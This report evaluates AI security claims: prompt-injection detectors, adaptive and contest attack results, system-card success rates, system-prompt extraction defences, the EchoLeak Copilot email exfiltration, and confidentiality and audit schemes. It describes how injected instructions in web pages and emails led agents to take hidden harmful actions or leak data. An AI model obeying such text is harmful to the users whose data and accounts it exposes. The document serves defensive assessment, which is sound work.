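PIGuard raised very few false alarms on prompt injection datasets in the tests by Waibl and colleagues, but it did worse on AgentDojo. It reduced the success rate of the search attack against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%, so the low false-positive rate on those datasets didn't carry over to the documents an agent works with.

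With Google's Model Armor in front of the same model, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases, and task completion fell to 59%. Google may have improved the filter since then.

Contest participants beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the search attack, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This favours the humans because it compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search attack, but the best individual who tried all 29 scenarios also did better, succeeding in 75%.

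Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, because their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail against these designs in most of the scenarios. Their results are strong evidence against relying on a model to recognize or resist hostile text, but they don't show that every defence fails.

### Perplexity's detector

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent, has published unusually full results for its own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains a prompt injection, usually one found on a real website. They trained the detector on 29,500 pairs and tested it on the rest.

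On HTML pages, BrowseSafe-Guard had an F1 score of 98.29 out of 100, which combines precision and recall. The best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 91.55. BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 score and its reported accuracy and false-positive rate together imply that it caught about 98% of the attacks.

The team then put the detector in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and attacked it in 1,024 tasks. The attacker program started with the original injection from a web page and revised it after each failure, for up to 64 tries.

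| Share of the 1,024 tasks | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the first try | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 tries | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 tries | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Agent completes the user's task when there is no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but attackers eventually succeeded in 84.18% of the tasks. These figures are compatible, partly because the first is a share of pages and the second is a share of tasks.

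One is the page format. The agent read its pages in Markdown, a simplified text format, where the detector had an F1 score of 93.26 and a false-positive rate of 7.40%. A buyer of this agent would have learned little from the 98.29 figure.

The figures also measure different things. The F1 score and the 94.53% describe single pages with fixed text. The 84.18% is the share of tasks in which at least one of up to 64 versions worked, so a task counts as a success for the attacker even if the first 63 versions failed. In 848 of the 862 successful attacks, the final version got past the detector. In the other 14, the detector blocked the page but the attacker still achieved the goal, for example because the goal was to disrupt the task.

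Even without the detector, 96% of the original injections failed against this agent, so blocking nearly all of them prevented few successful attacks.

The detector still helped somewhat, raising the average number of tries per attack from about 10 to 17, with each failed attack counted as 64 tries. It helped more against attacks meant to change something, such as a file or a message, where success within 64 tries fell from 82.13% to 66.67%. But users may not notice the attacks that still succeed, because in 182 of the 194 successful attacks of this kind on the protected agent, the agent also completed the user's task.

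Chen and colleagues also tested whether models resist the attacks they can recognize. They asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. When a model followed an injection, it had correctly flagged that page in the classification test 74% of the time. A vendor's figure for how well its model detects attacks is therefore poor evidence of whether its agent will resist them.

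### Two public contests

Public contests let many people attack the same models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply.

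Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives two other measures for these models. A "behavior" is one harmful action in one scenario, and the last row comes from rerunning 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
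| Behaviors broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Rerun attacks that succeeded | 2.5% | 45% |

In the contest, 99.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 failed, but attackers still got it to do more than a third of what they wanted. Anthropic could accurately cite the first result, and a critic the second.

The rates per attempt are hard to apply to real products. Participants saw the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which made attacking easier than it usually is in practice. The organizers also turned off extended reasoning for most models, including Opus 4.5 but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants could not continue an attack over several turns. The 272,000 attempts also include many that nobody submitted for judging, which count as failures. Of the 67,634 submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded. Participants saw the agent's response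 before deciding whether to submit, so most of the unsubmitted attempts probably did fail.

Gray Swan ran a larger contest in spring 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and broke every model on every behavior. Indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time, versus 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When the researchers reused the best attacks, one query broke 20% to 60% of behaviors, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them for most models.

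A year later, Opus 4.5 withstood every attack on 24 of 37 behaviors. This looks like progress, but the earlier contest had far more attempts and did not require attackers to hide what they had done.

### How small rates add up over many tries

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. The chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

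1 − (1 − p)^k

At 0.5% per try, 100 tries give 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. It overestimates the risk when some targets resist almost every attack. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 behaviors, an average of about 324 each. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have elicited about 80% of the behaviors. They elicited only 35%, so the successes must have been concentrated on the behaviors that were easier to elicit. Participants also spread their attempts unevenly.

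Treating tries as independent underestimates the risk when attackers learn from their failures. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, the first try succeeded in 1.37% of tasks. At that rate, eight independent tries would produce at least one success in about 10% of tasks, but attackers who adapted succeeded within eight tries in 60%.

Attacks on different customers are not independent either. In the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, variations on one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once someone finds such a template, many products may become vulnerable at once. The formula also does not account for vendors interrupting a series of attempts by blocking suspicious accounts or updating the model.

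### Whether such attackers are realistic

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break, so a vendor could object that their tests assume an attacker with unlimited time, computing power and information. But security researchers commonly assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. Some defences, such as encryption, are secure because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has. The team argues that a defence that a group of graphics processors can break in a day does not belong in this category.

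Most of the attacks didn't need huge resources. When the search attack succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Utah gave their attacker program at most ten rounds per page. The program had information about how the defence worked but no access to its internal weights. The attacks used ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to an attacker's page or download. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the final step, such as typing into a fake sign-in form. The average success rate was about 92%, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

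A stronger objection is that the attackers in these tests had information a real attacker may lack. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the filter's confidence scores, and the program that attacked BrowseSafe-Guard could analyze how the agent had responded. Someone who sends a hostile email to a stranger's assistant sees neither and may never learn whether the attack worked.

However, that person can practise on their own copy of the product, or even on a different product. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 on each of the other models, and between 44% and 81% of them worked, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues also found that successful attacks transferred to other agents without further changes.

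An attacker's practice copy won't match the customer's permissions and connected accounts exactly, so the success rate against a particular company is probably between the first-try rate and the adaptive rate. The adaptive rate is the safer basis for planning if the agent reads public web pages or mail from strangers, because anyone can send it a rehearsed attack.

### Attack rates in system cards

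Developers publish some attack success rates in system cards, their reports on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Before comparing two such rates, a reader has to check how many tries the attacker had, which tools the model could use and whether the safeguards were on.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much these conditions matter. According to VentureBeat, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, without any added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on, the results were very different:

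| Opus 4.6 operating a computer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| Within 200 attempts, without safeguards | 78.6% |
| Within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The same card could therefore support a claim that the attack success rate is 0% or 78.6%. These results also show the formula's limits. At 17.8% per try, at least one of 25 independent tries would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the 78.6% after 200 attempts suggests that attacks kept failing in some scenarios.

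For Anthropic's later models, Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, quotes adaptive attack success rates on coding tasks of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. This is a fivefold improvement, but how secure the models are depends on what the percentages count, which a buyer can check in the card. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeed, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. The model is far more secure if 0.41% is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts. The 2.09% for Opus 4.8 is comparable with the 0% for Opus 4.6 only if both tests used the same attacks.

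TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August 2026 that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in OpenAI's own tests. The rates were higher for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, the kind that matter most for an agent. The 0.05% therefore does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is more secure than Fable 5, whose 0.41% comes from adaptive attacks on coding tasks. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol", but that description does not include a rate.

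It is fairer to compare models that one tester attacked in the same way. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Chen and colleagues tested models from all three major US developers on their 1,024 tasks, without BrowseSafe-Guard:

| Model | Original injection, one try | Adaptive, up to 64 tries | Adaptive, only attacks meant to change something |
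|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

All three developers have released newer models since. GPT-5.5 looked the most secure against the original injections, but Sonnet 5 did much better under adaptive attack. A buyer worried about persistent attackers would have chosen the wrong model by relying on the fixed test.

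There is also good evidence that models improve from one generation to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because some attacks were selected for having succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for having succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro. But at most 369 attacks were selected this way. Even if all of them worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 36% of the others must have worked too, so most of the improvement remains.

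A model that has improved against old attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 92.87% attack success rate shows. The drop from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5 is more encouraging because those attacks were adaptive.

### A filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks

One simple defence did withstand an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with three secrets, including a login token, in its system prompt. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model and hides from users. An attacker program tried to extract the secrets, with ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

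Defences that depended on the model's judgement failed. With security rules added to the prompt, the attacker obtained nearly everything by round 49. Repeating the rules at the start and end of the prompt delayed this until round 277. This second defence had leaked only harmless fragments after 25 rounds, so it would have looked sound in a short test.

The successful defence was an output filter, written in ordinary code, that blocked any reply repeating text from the system prompt. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000. The test was long by either count.

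The filter succeeded because it only has to look for a known piece of text, a much narrower task than recognizing attacks, which can be phrased in endless ways. Like a sandbox, it enforces a fixed rule outside the model, so a prompt that manipulates the model has no effect on the filter.

The filter's protection was equally narrow, since it only stopped users from receiving exact copies of text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reply could reveal a secret in reworded or encoded form without triggering the filter. Their scoring also checked only for exact matches, so it would have counted such a leak as a success for the filter. The attacker program used these scores to decide which attempts to develop, so they did not steer it toward encoded leaks. The result therefore doesn't show that the secrets were safe from an attacker who would accept them in any readable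 form.

The researchers also conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but their results include a partial exception. When they removed the output filter and combined all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst leak was minor. Layers of imperfect defences can evidently limit the damage, at least for that many attempts. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product, so they gain if buyers distrust untested defences.

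Their most useful advice, which doesn't require a filter, is to keep secrets out of prompts and have a separate service perform any operation that needs a credential, because a model cannot reveal a password it has never received. Customer data is harder to withhold, since an assistant has to read a document to summarise it. An exact-match filter can only block text that the developer has identified as secret in advance, and it won't stop an agent from sending a file through a connected email account unless the developer also applies it to outgoing messages.

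## Promises about the confidentiality of customer data

When a vendor says customer data stays confidential, it may be promising not to train models on the data, to keep it only briefly, to stop its own staff from reading it, or to prevent the product from leaking it. A vendor can keep one of these promises and break another. For example, it may never train on its customers' emails but still store them for years.

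| Promise | How it could fail | Evidence an outsider could have |
|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | The vendor adds customers' prompts or files to its training data | Contract terms, or distinctive customer text that a later model reproduces |
| Limited retention | Copies survive in logs or backups | An auditor's inspection of the vendor's storage, or a checkable design that keeps nothing |
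| No access by staff | An engineer opens customer data while repairing a fault | Access records, or a checkable design that gives staff no way in |
| No leakage through the product | The product sends data to someone who shouldn't have it | The results of attacks on a test account |

Customers can test directly only for leakage. They could test indirectly for training by planting a unique phrase in their data and checking whether a later model repeats it. A repeat would be strong evidence of training, but the lack of one would prove little, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data.

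Retention and staff access are even harder to check from outside. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers generally cannot verify a cloud AI service's statement that it doesn't log certain data. The provider may also break its promise by accident, for example if a new version logs more than the old one or an administrator copies customer data while trying to fix a failing server. Apple had a reason to stress these weaknesses because it was introducing its own alternative, but they apply to any ordinary cloud service.

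### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

Only an organization's signed-in users can ask Copilot questions, and it draws on the emails and files that the user can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that leaked data to an outsider even though Copilot kept to these limits. The attacker sent an employee an email containing a prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal business, Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents and followed the hidden instructions. Its answer caused the employee's software to send confidential details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's injection detector,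 its filter for outside links and its restrictions on which sites Copilot's window could contact.

The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Unlike AWS with Code Interpreter, Microsoft had fixed the problem before it became public.

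Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because victims would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image and had little reason to complain. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft from an AI product in use, but the only known thefts were demonstrations by researchers.

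Microsoft could have kept every promise about training, retention and staff access, and Copilot could still have sent a customer's files to a stranger. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Excluding these messages is a stronger protection than a better filter, but it also prevents Copilot from using them to answer legitimate questions.

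### Windows Recall

Recall saves screenshots on a Windows PC so that the user can search for something they saw earlier. When Microsoft announced it in May 2024, the main privacy claim was that Recall would work locally on the user's PC. Local storage addresses worries about Microsoft's staff seeing the data or Microsoft using it for training, but it doesn't protect the data from other software on the same PC. Outside testers soon found that the preview kept screenshots and activity logs in unencrypted files, and security researcher Alexander Hagenah released a tool, TotalRecall, that could extract them.

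On 13 June 2024, Microsoft limited Recall to members of its Windows Insider testing program, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security*. Microsoft then redesigned the feature, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft's Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* lists the main changes: Recall now encrypts its data, requires the user to sign in through Windows Hello (Microsoft's system for face, fingerprint or PIN checks), filters out sensitive content such as financial information, and is off by default. In September 2024, Microsoft compared the new protected storage to a "locked box" that opens only with the user's permission.

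Hagenah tested the redesigned version and published a second tool in April 2026. CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) reports his finding that malware running under the user's account could still copy everything Recall had captured, without administrator rights and without breaking the encryption. In PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, Hagenah says "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early". The malware could wait until the user had signed in and Recall had decrypted the data, because Recall then passes the data to an ordinary process that the user's other programs can reach.

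Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, confirmed the result. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction*, he also noticed that Recall's database records some user activity that Microsoft had not disclosed. Microsoft reviewed Hagenah's report and closed it because it considered the behavior consistent with its intended protections.

Malware running under a user's account can often take its own screenshots, which partly supports Microsoft's position, but those screenshots would only cover activity after the infection, while Recall's record can also expose what the user did before it. The "locked box" description also overstates Recall's protection, since the user gives permission to Recall and not to every other program on the PC. Making Recall opt-in is an improvement, because a user who never turns it on has no such record to steal.

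### How a device checks Apple's servers

Some vendors have tried to let outsiders check their confidentiality promises. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The server has to decrypt such a request to answer it. Trail of Bits, a security company, explains in *PCC* (2024) that the known method of computing on encrypted data does not yet scale to large language models. The company nevertheless called Apple's design "exceptional".

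The design lets a user's device find out which software a server is running before it sends anything:

1. Apple adds a measurement of each software release to a public log. A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without leaving a trace.
2. When a server starts, its hardware accepts only code that Apple has signed for it, and measures that code.
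3. The user's device asks for available servers. Each one supplies an attestation, which is a signed statement of its measurements, and a certificate that Apple issued after inspecting the hardware.
4. The device checks the certificate and looks for the measurements in the public log. If they don't match a published release, the device sends nothing.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it.
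6. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data. It also changes its storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

Apple also tries to stop an attacker who controls one server from targeting a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and the system that assigns requests to servers receives no information that identifies the user.

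The device's check establishes which software is running, but not what that software does with the data. So that outsiders can find out, Apple publishes the compiled programs for every release within 90 days of adding it to the log or when the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company also provides source code for some key components and a virtual research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run and modify the server software. Apple pays up to $250,000 for a remote attack that reaches a user's request data outside the protected system, and up to $1 million for one that takes over a server completely.

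A researcher can therefore look for hidden logging in the software itself instead of relying on a privacy policy. Users still have to trust Apple for much of the system's security, because the company designs the chips, signs the software and issues the certificates. Researchers also can't rebuild the programs to confirm that they match their source code, because Apple has released only part of that code.

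### What outsiders found in Private Cloud Compute

For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues took apart the software on iPhones and Macs that connects to Apple's servers. They then built their own chat program and used it to send thousands of questions to the live service between December 2025 and early March 2026.

Apple's devices used the published protocol, and the answers did not depend on earlier requests, as one would expect if the servers deleted each request. But a server that kept copies without using them would give the same answers, so the test can't rule out storage.

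The team also changed the tokens that a device presents to prove it may use the service. A device has one long-lived token, which it uses to obtain batches of one-time tokens. The live service was less strict about both than Apple's documents and code suggested:

| What Apple had published | What the live service did |
|---|---|
| A one-time token is "single-use" | It accepted the same token two to five times |
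| The server verifies that a one-time token came from the device's long-lived token | It accepted a combination of tokens from two different Macs |
| The source code checks the signature on the long-lived token | It accepted a token with the signature overwritten |

None of this let the team read anyone else's request. The loose checks mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how much. A separate finding is more relevant to privacy, because extra data stored with the one-time tokens could reveal which requests came from the same device. According to the team, Apple limits this risk by giving all the necessary pieces only to the server that processes the request.

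Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks. AWS first responded in much the same way for Code Interpreter but later closed the gap. The signature result is a warning for auditors, because anyone who had read only Apple's source code would have concluded that the servers performed the check.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that users can't tell when their data leaves the device. Proofreading happens on the device, for instance, while summarising requires Apple's servers. Apple doesn't tell users about the difference and offers no setting that keeps everything on the device.

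A researcher at Sentry Security found a more serious flaw that could let an attacker with a privileged position on the network redirect a server's internal records to their own machine. In the researcher's test, those records included which app had made a request, how long the prompt was and how quickly the model answered, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. The attestation covered the approved software but not certain files that affected how the software behaved, so a user's device would have accepted the altered server.

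Apple fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $150,000. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), says only that an attacker "may be able to leak sensitive information". The researcher worked entirely in Apple's virtual environment, so there is no sign that real users' data leaked. They found the flaw with tools Apple had made public, which supports Apple's claim that outsiders can inspect the system.

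### The audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, which means Meta's servers can't summarise them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised a way to offer AI features while ensuring that nobody outside the conversation could access messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp".

Like Apple's system, Private Processing uses an outside relay and attestation. Meta runs it on hardware from AMD and Nvidia rather than on its own chips. This hardware creates trusted execution environments, which are protected areas meant to keep out the rest of the machine, including its operator. Meta paid two security companies to examine the system before launch.

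NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days reviewing the message summarization service, mainly by reading its source code, and retesting Meta's fixes. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC Group judged the system's privacy protection strong but warned that it depends on several critical components. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on its own review and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. heise online's *Writing Help* adds NCC Group's 21 findings for a total of 49, although the two companies may have found some of the same problems.

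Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the findings in detail:

| Weakness | What an attacker could have done | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after the measurement | A malicious Meta employee could have run code that recorded messages | Strict checks on those settings |
| The measurement left out data describing the server's hardware | Someone controlling the host machine could have read messages from memory | A new start-up program that verifies this data |
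| The system trusted the processor firmware's own report of its security updates | Outdated firmware with known flaws could have passed as current | A check against a certificate signed by AMD |
| Attestations were not tied to a particular connection | Someone who broke into one server once could have impersonated it indefinitely | A fresh value from the user's connection in each attestation |

Before the repairs, the promise that not even Meta could read messages was not true. An employee could have broken it while every user's phone reported that the server was genuine. The weakness in the settings closely resembles the one Sentry Security found at Apple. In both systems, the attestation covered the software but missed something that could change what the software did. Checking for such gaps is a good place for auditors of similar products to start.

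Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly addressed four. It left the other eight, all rated low or informational, unresolved, and *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes Meta's reasons. Trail of Bits writes that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, so on this evidence Meta largely kept its promise. Outsiders will find this hard to confirm for later versions because they still can't fully reproduce the software images that Meta runs.

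### Physical attacks on the hardware

Trusted execution environments are much weaker against someone who can open the server. Researchers at KU Leuven extracted protected data with a device that cost less than 50 euros and needed only limited physical access to the motherboard. Their attack, Battering RAM, works on an older type of memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that also works on the newer type and therefore affects the latest protections from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying it also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors.

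TEE.fail can extract the secret keys that a processor uses to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A user's device would then accept the false attestation and send its data to the unprotected machine, unless the system also checks the machine's identity.

Intel (2025) replied that its product is still not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. This position is defensible for customers who trust the data centre and worry about hackers elsewhere, but much less satisfactory for those promised that even the operator can't read their data, because the operator decides who enters the building.

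Private Processing relies on the AMD and Nvidia protections. Trail of Bits acknowledges that AMD's design does not fully cover advanced physical attacks, and reports that Meta had to add controls over which processors the system trusts. These controls should stop an attacker from using a key taken from a processor elsewhere, but they help less if a dishonest employee tampers with one of Meta's approved servers.

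The published attacks targeted Intel and AMD processors, not the Apple chips on which Private Cloud Compute originally ran. Apple photographs server components in high resolution during manufacture, fits each server with a tamper switch and checks it again on arrival. But some of the servers are in buildings run by other companies. EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers Apple's controls for setting up servers, but not physical security at those companies or the integrity of the AI service.

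Apple became more exposed to these attacks in June 2026, when it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google's servers, which use Intel and Nvidia protections. The company says it does not rely on those protections alone. It keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system, and for components that could leak user data, it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. An attacker with a key from a single Intel processor should therefore not be able to add a fake server. But Apple phased in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so early users of the Google servers did not have all of them.

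## What certificates, audits and vulnerability reports show

EY's report on Apple's servers is one of many audit documents that AI vendors offer as evidence of security. Vendors usually post them on a "trust page", where the most common are SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. For all three, an outside auditor reviews how a company manages its security or its AI work, but doesn't have to test the product by attacking it.

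### SOC 2 and the ISO standards

SOC 2 is a report that an accounting firm writes under the rules of the AICPA, the US accountants' association. The auditor examines the vendor's controls, such as who can log in to its servers and what staff do after a break-in. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether staff followed them over several months. For example, if the vendor's rule is to close employees' accounts the day they leave, a Type 1 auditor reads the rule, and a Type 2 auditor also checks when accounts were closed for a sample of former employees.

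| Mark | What the auditor examines | Period | Who writes the scope | Does the auditor have to attack the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of the vendor's controls | A single date | The vendor | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The design of the controls and whether they worked | Several months, often six to twelve | The vendor | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The system for managing information security | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | The vendor | No |
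| ISO/IEC 42001 | The system for managing AI | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | The vendor | No |

An auditor may ask to see a recent penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, but the vendor normally hires another firm to run that test.

Vendors have a lot of freedom to choose what an audit covers. A SOC 2 report must cover security, but the vendor decides whether to add confidentiality, privacy, availability and processing integrity. A vendor can therefore promise confidentiality and advertise a clean SOC 2 report that doesn't cover it. For the ISO standards, the vendor decides which products, teams and offices its management system includes.

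In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs, Limebear describes the scope of ISO/IEC 42001 as policies, leadership review and documentation. An auditor might check that a company considers prompt injection attacks before it launches an agent, but wouldn't measure how often those attacks succeed.

A SOC 2 auditor reports that certain controls worked over a past period. An attacker may still have found a way in that none of them covered, so Limebear goes too far in writing that SOC 2 shows the vendor's infrastructure "was secure" during that period.

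EY's report on Private Cloud Compute is a SOC 3 report, a short public version of a SOC 2 report. It covers the set-up of the servers but not the integrity of the AI service, though a buyer who saw only the title would probably assume it covered both. The flaw that let an attacker redirect a server's records was in the running software, so it was probably outside the report's scope.

### What an auditor can see and an attacker can't

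Certificates are still useful because they cover things that attack tests miss. Sending an agent a thousand hostile emails doesn't show whether a former engineer can still open the customer database, whether anyone reads the security logs, or whether the company would tell its customers about a theft. An auditor can check all of these using staff lists, log files and incident records. A Type 2 report that covers confidentiality may be the best evidence customers can get that a company keeps its promises about data retention and staff access.

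Logging and incident response matter most after an attack has succeeded, when good logs can help investigators reconstruct what happened. Of the 100 agents that Neelou and colleagues scored from documents, 37 did well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm, and 38 could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring was likely to react.

### Certificates made for AI agents

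The best-documented scheme that does include attacks is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched in 2025. AIUC submitted the text of its July 2026 release with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and misuse that could harm society.

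One requirement is a program of adversarial testing. Its controls call for tests at least quarterly and list prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls as examples. Under five more requirements, the vendor must have outside experts test at least every three months for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks that customers define, false statements and unsafe tool calls. The two requirements on misuse for cyberattacks and catastrophic weapons are much less strict, because they allow a vendor to "implement or document" guardrails.

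None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. Limebear says a company receives the certificate "upon passing", so AIUC must apply some threshold, but a buyer can't learn it from the requirements. Two certified agents could differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed.

ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. If AIUC spread the tests evenly, each category had about 417. Even if the agents had passed every test in a category, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.7% at 95% confidence, assuming independent tests. That figure would apply only to attacks like the ones AIUC tried. According to Limebear, each simulation is modeled on a real incident, which suggests that AIUC writes many of them in advance. A buyer should ask whether the testers also revised their attacks after each failed attempt, because adaptive attacks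 usually succeed far more often than fixed ones.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and normally covers specific products rather than the whole company, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, which sells customer service agents. ElevenLabs holds one for its voice agents. The accounting software company BlackLine announced its certification on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

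Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, took four weeks to certify a voice agent it built on the ElevenLabs platform, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. ElevenLabs says companies building on its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Checking shared controls only once makes sense, but the riskiest part of an agent is often what the customer connects to it. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has configured the agent safely.

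Two other organizations also include adversarial testing in their requirements or audit guidance:

| Scheme | Adversarial tests | How often | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC attacks the agent | At least every three months | None in the 51 requirements |
| Cloud Security Alliance, AI Controls Matrix | The auditor looks for records of attacks by independent specialists | An independent audit at least every 12 months | The guideline asks for records, not a result |
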